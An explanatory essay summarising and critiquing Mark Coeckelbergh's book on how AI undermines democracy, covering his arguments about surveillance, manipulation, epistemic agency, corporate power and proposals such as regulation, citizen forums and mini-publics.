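# Mark Coeckelbergh's "Why AI Undermines Democracy and What to Do About It"

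## What is the book, and what does it mean by AI and democracy?

*Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024) is a short book by Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna. Its central claim is that AI, "as it is currently developed and used", risks undermining the principles and knowledge on which democracies rest, and "does not contribute to the common good" (p. 120, quoted in Javadi's 2024 review in *International Affairs*). The principles are freedom, equality, fraternity, the rule of law and tolerance. The knowledge is what citizens need to discuss public matters sensibly; they "have to know what they are talking about", Coeckelbergh told *Rudolphina*, the University of Vienna's magazine (2024).

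Coeckelbergh's claim on page 120, in the executive summary for policy makers, is much weaker than the book's title. He says only that AI as people now build and use it risks undermining democracy, which leaves open that AI built and used differently might have other effects. In the introduction, he writes flatly that present-day AI "undermines" democracy's foundations. In a later interview with the UN's regional information centre, UNRIC's *Belgian philosopher*, he again limits the claim to current use and development but drops the word "risks". This affects how much evidence he needs, because a plausible mechanism and a few worrying cases are enough to show a risk, but showing that AI is undermining democracy now requires evidence of damage.

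### The author and the book

Coeckelbergh is Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology at the University of Vienna and has written several books on the ethics and politics of AI. He has advised the European Commission through its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The United Nations has since chosen him from more than 2,600 candidates for its 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

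Polity published the book in early 2024. It has about 150 pages, with eight chapters and an executive summary. Two translations appeared the same year, one in Spanish from Cátedra, titled *Por qué la IA debilita la democracia y qué hacer al respecto*, and one in Finnish. Coeckelbergh also lists Japanese and Dutch editions from 2025, a French one from 2026 and a forthcoming Korean one. He dated the preface June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, so the book's examples come from the first months of public excitement about chatbots and the preceding decade of social media.

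The book first diagnoses the problem and then proposes remedies. After the introduction, chapter 2 covers the history of technology and power, and chapter 3 discusses what AI and democracy are. Chapter 4 covers AI's effects on democratic principles, and chapter 5 its effects on knowledge and trust. Chapter 6 is about institutions and democratic control of AI. Chapter 7 discusses AI that supports democracy and a "new Renaissance" in education and culture. Chapter 8 is about the common good and communication.

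### Political philosophy and AI ethics

A lot of work in AI ethics either draws up principles or audits particular systems for bias. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, for instance, lists fairness, diversity and sustainability among its values. A well-known audit examined COMPAS, a program US probation and parole officers use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Coeckelbergh cites the audit's finding that COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk for black defendants than for white ones.

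Such an audit can show that a system's errors affect some people more than others. It leaves open whether a court should use the score at all, who should decide that, and what reasons the court owes the defendant. These are old questions in political philosophy, but AI ethics has made little use of the answers, as Henrik Skaug Sætra, a scholar at Østfold University College, noted in his endorsement of Coeckelbergh's previous book, *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022). Others have since called for a similar change using different approaches. In *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, Mühlhoff (2025) argues that AI ethics should be combined with political economy, feminism and postcolonial studies, and should examine how AI firms make their money. Coeckelbergh is also interested in power, but draws more on canonical sources such as Plato, Hannah Arendt, Jürgen Habermas and the republican tradition.

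The 2022 book was an introduction that asked what AI does to freedom, justice, democracy, power and the standing of non-humans. Reviewers found it useful but rather noncommittal. Arias Maldonado (2024), in *Filosofía política e inteligencia artificial*, complained that Coeckelbergh mostly set out opposing positions and posed questions without answering them. For example, the book left open whether AI leads to technocracy or could make a more deliberative democracy workable. He wrote that it also had no proper description of AI and no empirical evidence that AI manipulates people more effectively than advertisers or governments already do. Criado Grande (2024), in *Sospecho que el ordenador se equivocó*, could not see how the emancipatory politics Coeckelbergh hinted at would come about in practice. Babushkina (2023), in *Power, Knowledge, and AI in Political Decision-Making*, wanted an analysis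 of how data, information and knowledge differ, and doubted that AI systems produce knowledge at all. Neil Jordan, reviewing the book for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, thought it moved too fast and had too few concrete examples. Hegel's dialectic of master and slave, for instance, got a single sentence.

Coeckelbergh replied to the two Spanish reviewers in *Respuesta a las reseñas de Mark Coeckelbergh* (2024). He answered the complaint about neutrality by writing that he does not hesitate to take a position in the book on democracy, and that he tries to offer answers, including ways to bring innovation under democratic control. He conceded that manipulation still needs empirical and conceptual work, particularly to distinguish it from acceptable influence. He also defended a little hyperbole when it helps philosophers imagine what now looks impossible, provided finer analysis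 goes with it. The book's title is consistent with this view, since it is stronger than the book's thesis.

### Steering and rowing

The historical chapter starts with Plato, who in the *Republic* compares governing a state to steering a ship. His word for the steersman is *kybernetes*. Plato argues that steering takes expert knowledge, of the stars for example. The sailors, who stand for the people, are ignorant, quarrelsome and often drunk in Coeckelbergh's paraphrase, so they shouldn't steer. Plato distrusted democracy and wanted trained philosopher-kings to rule.

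In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener used the same Greek word to name cybernetics, his new science of control and communication in animals and machines, which later influenced computing. A cybernetic system has a goal, measures how far it is from that goal and corrects itself, as an autopilot does. Coeckelbergh asks whether societies should now put an autopilot in the ship of state. Guardians who governed with AI would be Plato's guardians with better instruments, and he calls this an authoritarian form of technocracy, or rule by experts.

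The history of a word proves little about AI, since plenty of democratic institutions have undemocratic ancestors. The chapter's material history is a better argument, with its examples of rulers repeatedly turning new techniques into means of central control. Rome held its empire together with some 80,000 kilometres of well-built roads between the capital and the frontiers. Writing probably began with the accountants of cities such as Uruk, in Mesopotamia, who needed it to run the economy, and it helped some people exercise power over others. Nineteenth-century nation states gathered data on their citizens to discipline and govern them. Here Coeckelbergh draws on Michel Foucault, who described how the French police and the Napoleonic administration extended surveillance from particular suspects to everybody.

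Coeckelbergh does not conclude that technology must centralize power. He notes that Athenian democracy had its own technologies for allotment, timekeeping and voting. He also rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and politics has to follow. He has to, because otherwise the second half of the book would have no purpose. The handful of examples gives a reason not to expect AI to spread power unless people make an effort, but it cannot establish how often new technologies have centralized power.

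Coeckelbergh writes that neither citizens nor elected governments decided what part AI should play in society. Companies decide this in their boardrooms and laboratories, above all in Silicon Valley, for people on several continents. Ahn, in *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants "Democratic AI" to Build a Common World*, quotes the passage in which Coeckelbergh returns to Plato's ship (p. 19). People want to be masters of the new technologies, he writes, but "we do not steer but we are steered". At worst they are the rowers, who produce the data from which others grow rich. Plato worried that the crew was too ignorant to steer, whereas Coeckelbergh worries that the crew does the work while a private owner picks the destination, which would be a problem even if the owner steered well.

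### Why AI is not a neutral tool

Coeckelbergh thinks AI shapes what people do and even what they aim at. He rejects the common view that it is a tool whose effects depend on what its users want to do with it, and compares it with guns. People kill people, but a gun makes killing easier and encourages it, and without guns there would be fewer killings. He sums up his view in the 2022 book by calling AI "political through and through".

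Coeckelbergh's introduction describes a controversy over the Austrian public employment service, AMS, which used an algorithm to profile job seekers. Critics accused the system of discriminating unjustly against some of them. Such discrimination can arise even when the programmers want only accuracy and the agency wants only value for money. A program might estimate a person's chances of finding work from the records of earlier job seekers. If employers used to turn away mothers of small children, the program will predict poor chances for such mothers now. If the agency then spends its training budget on people with better prospects, it helps make the prediction come true and deepens the old inequality.

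Arias Maldonado was not persuaded by the general claim in the 2022 book. He accepts that every technology makes some uses possible and so has some character of its own, but he considers AI unusually versatile. A person can ask ChatGPT how to make a Molotov cocktail or about the life of Saint Teresa. Such a flexible technology may be closer to neutral than most. If so, the task is to separate legitimate uses from bad ones.

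I think both men can be right, because "neutral" can mean two things. If it means that a technology has only the effects its users intend, AI is not neutral, and the employment example makes that plausible. If it means that AI as such favours no particular politics, AI's versatility suggests that it is neutral. Coeckelbergh cannot really deny this, since his closing chapters call for AI that promotes democracy. He has to hold that AI's political effects depend on its makers, owners and surroundings, and that those effects are bad at present. That supports the qualified thesis, but not the title's general claim that AI undermines democracy.

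### What counts as AI

The book defines AI by contrasting two ways of making a program. In a rule-based system, also called "good old-fashioned AI", programmers write the rules. An employment office might have a rule that anybody out of work for more than a year gets a place on a training course. In machine learning, programmers instead give the computer many examples, and it adjusts the numbers inside a statistical model until the model's outputs fit the examples. Large language models such as ChatGPT are machine learning systems trained on enormous amounts of text. Pieper (2024), in *Book Review*, describes the book as following the shift from rule-based systems to machine learning.

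The shift from written rules to machine learning has political consequences. A job seeker can read a written rule, call it unfair and ask a politician to change it, but a learned model may produce only a score, with no stated rule to object to. Machine learning also needs large amounts of data, much of it about people, which gives anyone who wants better models a motive to watch people more closely. In his review of the 2024 book, Jan Bentz still finds the definition of AI thin, because Coeckelbergh says little about what AI is beyond this contrast.

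### What counts as democracy

Coeckelbergh told *Rudolphina* that he supports deliberative democracy, the view that democracy consists of citizens reasoning together about public matters as well as voting on them. This goes further than the minimal view, on which a country is a democracy if its citizens choose their rulers in fair elections and can vote them out. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of where this reasoning happens. His public sphere consists of the coffee houses, newspapers and meetings in which private people argue about public affairs and form opinions that a government has to take into account. The arguing is meant to let people hear reasons they had not thought of and sometimes change their minds. Without it, as Ahn quotes Coeckelbergh (p. 46), public opinion is just "a collection of private opinions".

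Coeckelbergh's idea of democracy includes participation as well as deliberation. He thinks citizens should help shape the life they share, not only have an occasional say in who runs it. His separate paper *Democracy as communication* (2024) treats communication as part of democracy itself, not merely as a means to good decisions.

He also draws on republicanism, the tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the US party) that ties freedom to active citizenship and to not living under anyone's arbitrary power. Modern republicans call this freedom non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will, whether or not they use it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives orders. The slave suffers no interference, but republicans still consider the slave unfree because the master could start giving orders at any time and the slave could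 do nothing about it.

Republicans also hold that politics should serve the common good, meaning what is good for a political community as a whole rather than the sum of its members' private preferences. This definition helps reconcile two of Coeckelbergh's claims. He says without qualification that AI as now used does not contribute to the common good, but he grants in the introduction that it brings society "many benefits and opportunities". Both claims can hold if AI benefits people individually, for example as customers or patients, without improving the community's shared life. Read more literally, the claim about the common good looks too strong.

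An invented example shows how much the thin and rich views of democracy can differ. A town hands its budget to an AI system run by a private company. The system uses residents' data to work out what each of them would like, then spends the money to satisfy as many of these wishes as it can. Every four years the residents vote on whether to keep the system, by secret ballot and with an honest count, and they always keep it because the buses run on time. The town passes the voting test, but its residents never have to hear one another's reasons and have nothing to do between ballots. The company could quietly change how the system weighs their wishes, and they could not stop it until the next ballot, so they live under domination even if the company never makes such a change. And because the system only adds up private wishes, nobody asks what sort of town it ought to be.

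Much of Coeckelbergh's case therefore depends on his definition. A reader who thinks that democracy is the power to vote rulers out could accept every fact about this town and still say that its democracy is working well. For readers who share the richer ideal, Coeckelbergh has to show that AI has moved democracies further from it, or is likely to. No democracy has ever lived up to that ideal, with or without AI, so the fact that democracies fall short of it now does not show that AI has undermined them.

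## How does the book say AI undermines democracy?

Coeckelbergh argues that AI damages democratic principles (chapter 4) and citizens' knowledge and trust (chapter 5). He also makes an argument about power throughout the book. He doesn't number the steps in his arguments, but numbering them makes the arguments easier to check.

### Freedom, equality and the right to appeal

The argument about principles goes roughly like this:

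1. Machine learning finds patterns in data about people, and often gives no reasons for its results.
2. Governments and companies use these patterns to watch people, influence them and make decisions about them.
3. Surveillance and manipulation make people less free, biased decisions make them less equal, and decisions without reasons leave them unable to appeal.
4. Democracy needs free and equal citizens who live under the rule of law, so it suffers.

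Surveillance most obviously threatens freedom when a government punishes people for what it sees. On the republican view of freedom, people are also less free if officials punish nobody but can search everyone's messages whenever they like. This holds only if the power is arbitrary. If officials need a warrant, and courts sometimes refuse one, citizens are much freer, even with the same software.

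Manipulation threatens freedom differently, because it changes what people believe before they choose. Ahn quotes Coeckelbergh asking what "your freedom to vote" means if somebody has manipulated your political beliefs (p. 62).

Biased systems such as COMPAS threaten equality because they score people using the records of others who resemble them. Human officials have prejudices too, though, so AI undermines equality only if it does worse than the officials it replaces. It could, since one program can repeat the same mistake in every office in the country. But auditors could count COMPAS's errors because it gave every defendant a score, while a prejudiced parole officer leaves no such record.

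Fraternity, the sense that citizens belong together, is harder to measure. Ahn reads the book as saying that the deepest threat is to these bonds, because platforms isolate and divide people and wear down their trust and tolerance. Biased sorting might contribute, since Coeckelbergh suggests in *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025) that AI may encourage people to distinguish between in-groups and out-groups by putting them into categories. But many people never find out which category a program has put them in, which should limit the effect.

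The argument about the rule of law seems to me the strongest of these. To appeal against a decision, you need to know the reasons for it. If an office refuses a woman a training course because its records wrongly show that she has a job, she can prove the mistake with her dismissal letter. But she can't tell what to dispute if the office refuses her because a model gave her a low score. Well-meaning designers and bureaucrats can cause this problem without intending to.

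Some of this opacity comes from commercial secrecy rather than machine learning. A company may keep a simple formula secret, and a legislature can make it publish the formula. But even if a company published the billions of numbers inside a large model, the woman could not learn from them why she got her score. The legislature would have to forbid the use of such a model in these decisions or make the office give its own reasons.

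### Control over one's own beliefs

The main concept in the argument about knowledge is epistemic agency, a person's control over how they form and revise their own beliefs. Coeckelbergh had worked out much of this argument before the book appeared, in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022), and in an Oxford talk, *Is AI bad for democracy?* (2023). Its steps are:

1. Voting and public argument only make sense if citizens have some control over their political beliefs.
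2. AI increasingly selects or writes what citizens read.
3. It can do this in ways that make it harder for them to examine their beliefs and change them.
4. Citizens then have less epistemic agency, and so less power to act as citizens.

The first step of the argument holds even if democracy is only voting, because a brainwashed voter can mark a ballot without expressing a view of her own. Deliberative democracy also requires citizens to open their beliefs to discussion and be willing to give them up.

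Coeckelbergh borrows an example that the philosopher Patrick Bondy used to discuss whether people can choose their beliefs. A woman called Claire grows up among white supremacists and comes to believe that white people, including her, are superior. Later she learns that there is no scientific evidence for this. Coeckelbergh imagines Claire using social media and asks whether she can still change her mind, to show how AI might get in the way.

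A campaign that benefits from Claire's racism might deliberately manipulate her. It could use data about her to work out which messages move people like her, then send her advertisements that keep her beliefs in place, a practice called microtargeting. Coeckelbergh gives the real example of Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and used Facebook users' data without their consent. In his account, AI sorted voters by personality type and automatically tested thousands of variations of an advertisement. Such a campaign would influence Claire without her knowledge or consent, though it wouldn't force her to believe anything.

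Now suppose nobody is targeting her. She looks up who succeeds in her society and finds that white people do better on average. The figure is true and easy to find, but explaining it takes work, so she stops there and feels that her view is confirmed. Coeckelbergh calls this the "defaulting" of statistical knowledge, by which he means that people get correlations unless they make an effort to look for causes.

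Coeckelbergh (2023) told his Oxford audience that he was "not so sure about this point", and he was right to hesitate. He says that causal knowledge would show Claire that skin colour has no causal relation to success. But discrimination is a causal relation between the two. Claire needs to learn that discrimination can explain the figure even if no group is superior. He also seems to confuse how a program works with what people can learn from it. His example in the talk is ChatGPT, which he describes as counting which words occur together. But a program built on word statistics can still produce a causal explanation if Claire asks for one.

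Claire might also end up in an epistemic bubble or an echo chamber, because a recommender algorithm shows her more of what she liked before and most of her online friends agree with her. Coeckelbergh takes the distinction between the two from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. In an epistemic bubble, other voices are missing, so Claire never meets the argument that might change her mind. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust other voices, so she meets the argument and dismisses it. Coeckelbergh says this matters only "in so far" as bubbles exist, and he cites research in which internet users do come across opposing views.

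If enough people are in Claire's position, the public sphere changes too. Algorithms learn each person's preferences and select content for each person separately, so citizens can hold opinions without ever defending them to one another. Public opinion then becomes a "collection of private opinions" (p. 46). An opinion poll might not show the change, because the answers would be the same either way.

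### Losing the line between true and false

Fake news can give people false beliefs, but in the 2022 paper Coeckelbergh worries more that people will stop trusting their own ability to tell what is true. If any video might be fake, people can't trust what they see. He suggests that they may even feel "epistemic shame" because machines can deceive, and detect deception, better than they can. They would then need those machines, or the experts who run them, to tell them what is real. This would resemble Plato's rule by philosopher-kings, with "data science kings" in their place.

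Coeckelbergh's example of a political deepfake, meaning a video faked with AI, is a poor one because it was made with ordinary video editing. In the 2019 video, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, seemed to stammer drunkenly through a news conference. Trump posted it and it got millions of views. The case shows that a crude fake can spread widely on social media, which is a reason to worry, but not about AI specifically.

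Coeckelbergh draws on Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). Arendt wrote that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is somebody for whom the difference between fact and fiction, or true and false, no longer exists, rather than the convinced Nazi or Communist. Coeckelbergh infers that if AI blurs this difference, it helps create the conditions for totalitarianism.

This inference is weaker than it looks. Arendt describes the people whom a totalitarian regime can most easily rule, and such regimes create the confusion themselves by lying consistently. It doesn't follow that confusion from another source will produce such a regime. Confused citizens might just stop following politics, which would harm democracy without leading to totalitarianism. Coeckelbergh is sometimes suitably cautious. In Hulstaert's (2026) interview with him for the Belgian magazine *Knack*, *Europa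 moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, he said only that such a situation *can* be a breeding ground for totalitarianism.

### What language models add

The 2022 paper came out eight days before ChatGPT, and the AI in it is mostly the AI behind social media feeds and search engines. Coeckelbergh turns to chatbots in *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (2025), where he lists five risks:

- Chatbots produce falsehoods. Sometimes a model makes something up, which people call hallucination, and sometimes a campaigner uses a model to write lies. Voters then decide on the basis of things that aren't so.
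- False material becomes so common that people can't work out what is true, even when they try. This is the situation that worried Arendt.
- Groups hear only their own version of the truth. They may become too certain to listen, or conclude that every group has a truth of its own, and in either case they have little reason to argue with outsiders.
- People stop caring about truth. Coeckelbergh borrows the charge that chatbots produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk without any concern for whether it is true. If citizens come to share this indifference, the best demagogue wins.
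- Knowledge gets stuck in the past. Models learn from old texts and increasingly from the output of other models, which Coeckelbergh calls "epistemic incest". What they say may be true but out of date, and it may leave out feelings and experiences that nobody has written down.

To illustrate the last risk, imagine a council that asks a chatbot what its residents care about. The chatbot was trained on years of complaints about parking, so it answers that they care about parking. Rents have since doubled, but residents discuss that at home, where their conversations don't become data. The council therefore gets an outdated account of their concerns. Coeckelbergh adds, following the philosopher Daniel Innerarity, that AI can make knowledge look complete, when politics always involves deciding under uncertainty.

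Coeckelbergh grants that Google searches and bad advice from friends can also mislead people, but he thinks chatbots are worse because their makers design them to produce convincing text "without including any aim to produce the truth". This conflicts with the same paper's statement that developers generally intend their models' output to be true and try to avoid hallucinations. It is more defensible to say that training doesn't guarantee truth and that fluent writing hides the errors. The risk of outdated information also depends on the design, since a chatbot that searches the web can find current news.

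Coeckelbergh's list also includes two opposite problems, that people are too uncertain to believe anything and that they are too certain to listen. Both could occur, in different people or in the same person on different subjects. But unless he predicts who will end up in which state, almost any change in public confidence could count as evidence for his view.

### Companies, states and "technofascism"

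The argument about power is less concerned with what citizens believe than with who decides:

1. A few companies control the development of AI.
2. They decide what to build, while citizens supply the data without having a say.
3. States can use the same technology to watch, censor and influence people.
4. Decisions about citizens' shared life therefore move out of their reach, and governments that want to escape democratic control have better tools for it.

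Coeckelbergh needs to explain why private companies' control over the development of AI undermines democracy when their control over the development of washing machines did not. His papers contain a good answer, which is that AI affects how citizens learn about politics and talk to one another. Whoever controls it therefore has some power over the people who are supposed to hold the powerful to account. *AI and Epistemic Agency* describes this as a kind of inequality, in which some people and organizations have more power than others to shape beliefs, both their own and other people's.

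Coeckelbergh gave Hulstaert a recent example of the companies' side of this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had imagined AI as a utility like water or electricity, which private companies would sell by the meter. People would then be paying for something their own knowledge helped to produce. Coeckelbergh replied on X that he saw a future in which people like Altman are not allowed to make money from "our" shared knowledge, intelligence and communication.

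The book uses the terms "digital authoritarianism" and even "digital totalitarianism" for states' use of AI (p. 5). In the 2022 paper, Coeckelbergh mentions the accusation that China used search algorithms to push state media's articles about Xinjiang and the Uyghur minority to the top of the results. He also considers the objection that AI might spread power more widely. He answers that people once hoped the internet would do the same, and that signs of it are hard to spot. That was a fair answer in 2022, but many people can now download a capable model and run it themselves. This spreads some power, although very few people could afford to train one.

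Coeckelbergh went further in *Technofascism* (2026), an article published in the journal *AI & Society* in January. He argues there that digital technologies, their governance and their political context mirror features of fascism, and he calls for resistance. He gave Hulstaert a list of these features:

- surveillance by companies as well as states
- us-against-them thinking on social media
- propaganda that is better targeted and harder to see
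- machines that take on the authority bureaucracies used to have
- close ties between big tech and political power
- a new militarism, for which he names the data-analysis company Palantir

The book mostly warns about where AI could lead, whereas the article compares the present with fascism. In the interview Coeckelbergh also describes control without open force. He takes this idea from Herbert Marcuse, who argued in the 1960s that consumer capitalism gives people false needs and leaves them thinking they are free. Coeckelbergh thinks AI strengthens this effect, so that people are disciplined through pleasure, convenience and automation while feeling that they choose for themselves. He adds that we don't yet live in a complete nightmare, and that he uses the word "technofascism" as rhetoric to wake people up.

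The word "fascism" has drawbacks here. Historical fascists relied on street violence, prisons and murder, so a fascism that works through convenience lacks much of what made fascism terrible. Consumer capitalism, which Marcuse criticized, may be a closer comparison. Anton Shekhovtsov argues in *Worse than Fascism* (2026), without addressing Coeckelbergh, that the label "techno-fascism" is misleading and may make people resist less effectively. He prefers "techno-oligarchy", and thinks techno-oligarchy is the more dangerous of the two.

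### Does influence mean a loss of agency?

Everybody gets beliefs from other people, so Coeckelbergh has to say which influences reduce agency. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, he points to influences that make a belief take more effort to change. Claire remains free to change her mind, but her surroundings make keeping the old belief "the cheaper option". He compares this with nudging, which means arranging choices so that people tend to pick one option, as when a supermarket displays organic food prominently.

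The effort it takes to revise a belief can't be the whole test. A different Claire might grow up believing in equality, with a feed that makes it harder for her to become a racist. Her belief would also be harder to revise, but few people would say democracy had lost anything. Coeckelbergh writes that the original Claire would find it easier to drop her racism if the moral belief that racism is wrong influenced her, so he must think some influences help agency.

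A better test would be whether an influence leaves people able to notice and weigh reasons against what they believe. Hidden political targeting usually fails this test, and a good school passes it. Recommender algorithms could pass or fail, depending on what they recommend and whether users can change it. The test fits most of Coeckelbergh's examples, but he hasn't settled on one like it.

It is also unclear how much of the harm to blame on AI. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that false rumours in villages, bubbles in small communities and misleading uses of statistics all existed before AI. He thinks AI and social media make these old problems spread faster and further, and tailor them to each individual. He also writes that when people fear "AI", what they fear is always other people's use of it. In the later paper, he writes that the problem is "not AI in itself" but its interplay with social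 media and users.

That is sensible, but it means much of the diagnosis isn't specifically about AI. Cambridge Analytica needed Facebook's data and a market for political advertising as well as clever software. Without machine learning, advertisers would still pay for people's attention, and a few companies would still own the platforms where people talk. The arguments about unexplained scores and machine-written falsehoods depend much more on AI.

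Coeckelbergh's papers are clearer than the book's title about whether he is describing a risk or an effect. He presents the 2022 paper as conceptual argument, but says its claims could also be read as empirical hypotheses. In the Oxford talk, he says that AI makes epistemic agency "at least more difficult" to exercise, and calls this a risk. His arguments support the claim that there is a risk, since each step is plausible and some have real examples, but they don't show how large it is. That depends on facts such as how many votes targeted advertisements change, and how often people who see fakes stop trusting their own judgement.

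## What does the book propose, and what stands in the way?

Coeckelbergh wants citizens to have more control over AI, and he wants AI to help them act as citizens. The first aim, democratizing AI, means giving citizens and their representatives influence over how AI is developed and used, and he discusses it mainly in chapter 6. Chapter 7 covers the second, AI for democracy, which means designing AI to support democratic life, for example public discussion. Pieper quotes Coeckelbergh as writing that a conception of democracy should guide both.

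A city could easily use AI that supports democracy without giving residents democratic control over it. Its council might secretly buy a chatbot that helps residents discuss rents, and the seller might be able to change it at will. A city could just as easily democratize AI that doesn't help public discussion, for example by letting residents vote on the rules for software that times the traffic lights.

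### Regulating the companies

The book proposes that legislators and regulators oversee the large technology companies to limit surveillance, unfair or unexplained decisions, and the companies' power over public life. Coeckelbergh calls for regulation and education that "create possibilities for non-domination and communication" in the abstract of *AI, Democracy, and the Common Good*, a talk on the book for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI before it was published. To secure non-domination, regulators would need the power to stop companies before they do harm, as well as to fine them afterwards.

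The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act of 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavy duties on the makers of high-risk ones, including risk management, documentation, transparency and human oversight. These duties address several of the harms in chapter 4, but they don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. But the amendment also strengthened the Act by adding a ban on "nudification" apps.

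Coeckelbergh had already complained in April 2026 that Europe presents itself as the world's regulator of AI but is inconsistent about it. He told Hulstaert that the current European Commission was weakening the rules while big tech's power kept growing. But he doesn't think stricter rules would be enough. He thinks Europe should also build its own technology and encourage companies to work differently, and that the Commission invests too little in this. He admits that European products would have to be good enough to be a credible alternative. That is a large condition, since few people would leave OpenAI for a more ethical chatbot if its answers were mediocre.

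He also wants developers to build democratic values into AI from the start, because regulation, as he told Rudolphina, "tends to lag behind". They might, for instance, design a recommender system to show people a wider range of views. This would remedy the unintended harms. But somebody still has to decide what the values require, and if a team of engineers in California does, their company could gain more power over citizens, however good the team's intentions.

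### The technocratic shortcut

Coeckelbergh takes up this problem in a 2024 paper on the democratic deficit in AI governance. Organizations across AI policy, including OpenAI and the UN, agree that AI should serve the common good, and on general goods such as fairness, security and sustainability. The trouble is the technocratic shortcut, in which companies and governments turn these vague words into specific laws and software without asking citizens what the words should mean.

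Philosophers disagree about who should define the common good. On a substantive theory, you can work out what it is in advance, for example from human needs. On a procedural theory, it is whatever a fair democratic procedure produces, which guards against rulers who impose their own definition. Coeckelbergh takes a position in between. He thinks people can agree in advance on general goods such as a clean environment, but citizens must decide together what these goods require and be able to reopen the question later. Experts should inform the discussion, and constitutional rights can protect it from arbitrary power. He also thinks taking part in the discussion is valuable in itself.

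Coeckelbergh's main example of the shortcut is the AI Act. In December 2023 a small number of representatives of the European Parliament and the member states' governments negotiated crucial parts of it, and citizens had no way to take part or contest the result. A defender of representative democracy could easily reply that citizens elected the Parliament. Coeckelbergh's complaint therefore depends on his richer idea of democracy, in which voting for representatives isn't enough.

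Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026) describes a better example from the same law. The Act requires human oversight but leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Industry and technical experts dominate the committees, and civil society groups often lack the resources to attend. So unelected people are deciding how much oversight is enough, and even someone with a thin idea of democracy could object to that.

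### Politicians, experts and citizens

Coeckelbergh's most distinctive institutional proposal is a lasting forum for politicians, technology leaders and citizens. Governments would presumably have to set it up. Professional mediators would help participants understand one another, since a programmer and a pensioner may mean different things by "fair". The forum, which he described to Rudolphina, is meant to give politicians and citizens a say in decisions that companies now largely make.

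Ahn asks how citizens and experts are supposed to work together. In his reading, citizens define the common good and experts implement it. But implementing it often involves political choices. Suppose citizens decide that an employment office's software should treat men and women fairly. The programmer then has to choose whether it should make the same number of mistakes about each group or recommend the same number of people from each for training. These goals can conflict, and choosing between them is a political decision, so the citizens would have to be involved again.

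The forum is a partial reply, because it would let people go back and forth between ends and means. Ahn adds that Coeckelbergh acknowledges the idea needs more work, but he develops it little in the 2024 paper. He says there that citizens should help decide how hospitals use AI to read medical scans, with input from doctors and engineers, but he doesn't say whose view would prevail if they disagreed. It is also unclear why technology companies would obey a forum that had no power over them.

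A second, more powerful institution would be a body of citizens chosen by lot, an idea Coeckelbergh borrows from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. Bentz calls it an "open mini-republic", but Landemore's own term is "mini-public". In an interview with Swissinfo, *Parliaments project a distorted image of people and their problems*, she says it would have the power to make laws or set the agenda, and would supplement or even replace elected institutions. This could reduce the influence of professional politicians and their donors, and give ordinary people time to reason about public matters.

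Bentz finds this utopian because Coeckelbergh treats democracy as a good idea that has never reached its full potential, which makes it vague and distant. The charge is too strong against mini-publics in general. Ireland has had a Citizens' Assembly since 2016, and Coeckelbergh's 2024 paper mentions existing experiments with deliberative polling, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue and talks to experts before giving its opinion. The charge fits better if the mini-public is to make binding laws. Voters can remove a legislator who makes a bad law, but they could neither choose nor remove citizens picked by lot, which should worry a republican. Coeckelbergh begins to answer this worry by insisting that citizens must be able to contest laws, but he would need to say how they could do it.

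Chapter 6 also gives AI a supporting role. According to Bentz, AI could offer citizens more varied information and act as a gatekeeper that shields democracy from populist and authoritarian threats. Coeckelbergh wants democratically accountable people, not technology executives, to have final control over it. The gatekeeper role seems to be the most dangerous proposal in the book. An elected government is accountable, but it also has an interest in calling its opponents populists, and it could use a filter against populism to stay in office. The safeguard would have to be a body independent of both the government and the technology companies.

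### Who should own AI?

Coeckelbergh considers changing who owns the technology. In a platform cooperative, the people who use or work on a platform own it together, as drivers might own a taxi app. A state or city could also own some of the infrastructure. Either change would answer the complaint that citizens do the work while others set the direction and get rich. But Ahn reports that Coeckelbergh doesn't endorse any one model, and so leaves open whether AI could be democratic under regulated capitalism.

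Bentz reads Coeckelbergh as more radical. He objects that Coeckelbergh wants to socialize private institutions and data, and doubts that this is practical or politically balanced. The 2024 paper is closer to Ahn's reading. It lists whether AI should be a commons, and whether companies may profit from publicly available data, as questions for democratic debate. Coeckelbergh's later statements on private profit are mixed. In a 2026 interview he looked forward to a future in which people like Sam Altman may not make money from shared knowledge, but he also wanted Europe to encourage companies.

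One decent reason for not choosing is that public ownership moves power from companies to the state, and Coeckelbergh also worries about what states do with AI. If the aim is non-domination, whether the owner can act arbitrarily matters more than who the owner is. A private tenant with strong legal rights, for example, may be freer than a public housing tenant without them. Still, this doesn't answer Ahn's question, because it is uncertain whether any government could give users such rights against companies this large.

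Bentz also objects to what he describes as the book's call for a form of world government. Coeckelbergh's 2024 paper doesn't reply directly but takes a milder view. He says the common good exists at several levels, from a local community to humanity, and people needn't choose between them. He thinks states could pursue a common good of humanity by treaty. The UN panel on which he now sits writes no laws, he told Hulstaert, and only supplies knowledge for policy, much as the UN's climate panel does. Its mandate leaves out military AI, which he has criticized.

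### The press and the schools

Two of the remedies are meant to help citizens directly. One, Ahn reports, is a revitalized press that would hold the platforms to account. Journalists would help limit the companies' power by exposing what they do, and would give people a shared set of facts that makes it easier to tell true from false. The obvious obstacle is money, because newspapers have lost much of their advertising to the platforms they are supposed to watch. Many also depend on those platforms for readers, so somebody else would have to pay for the reporting.

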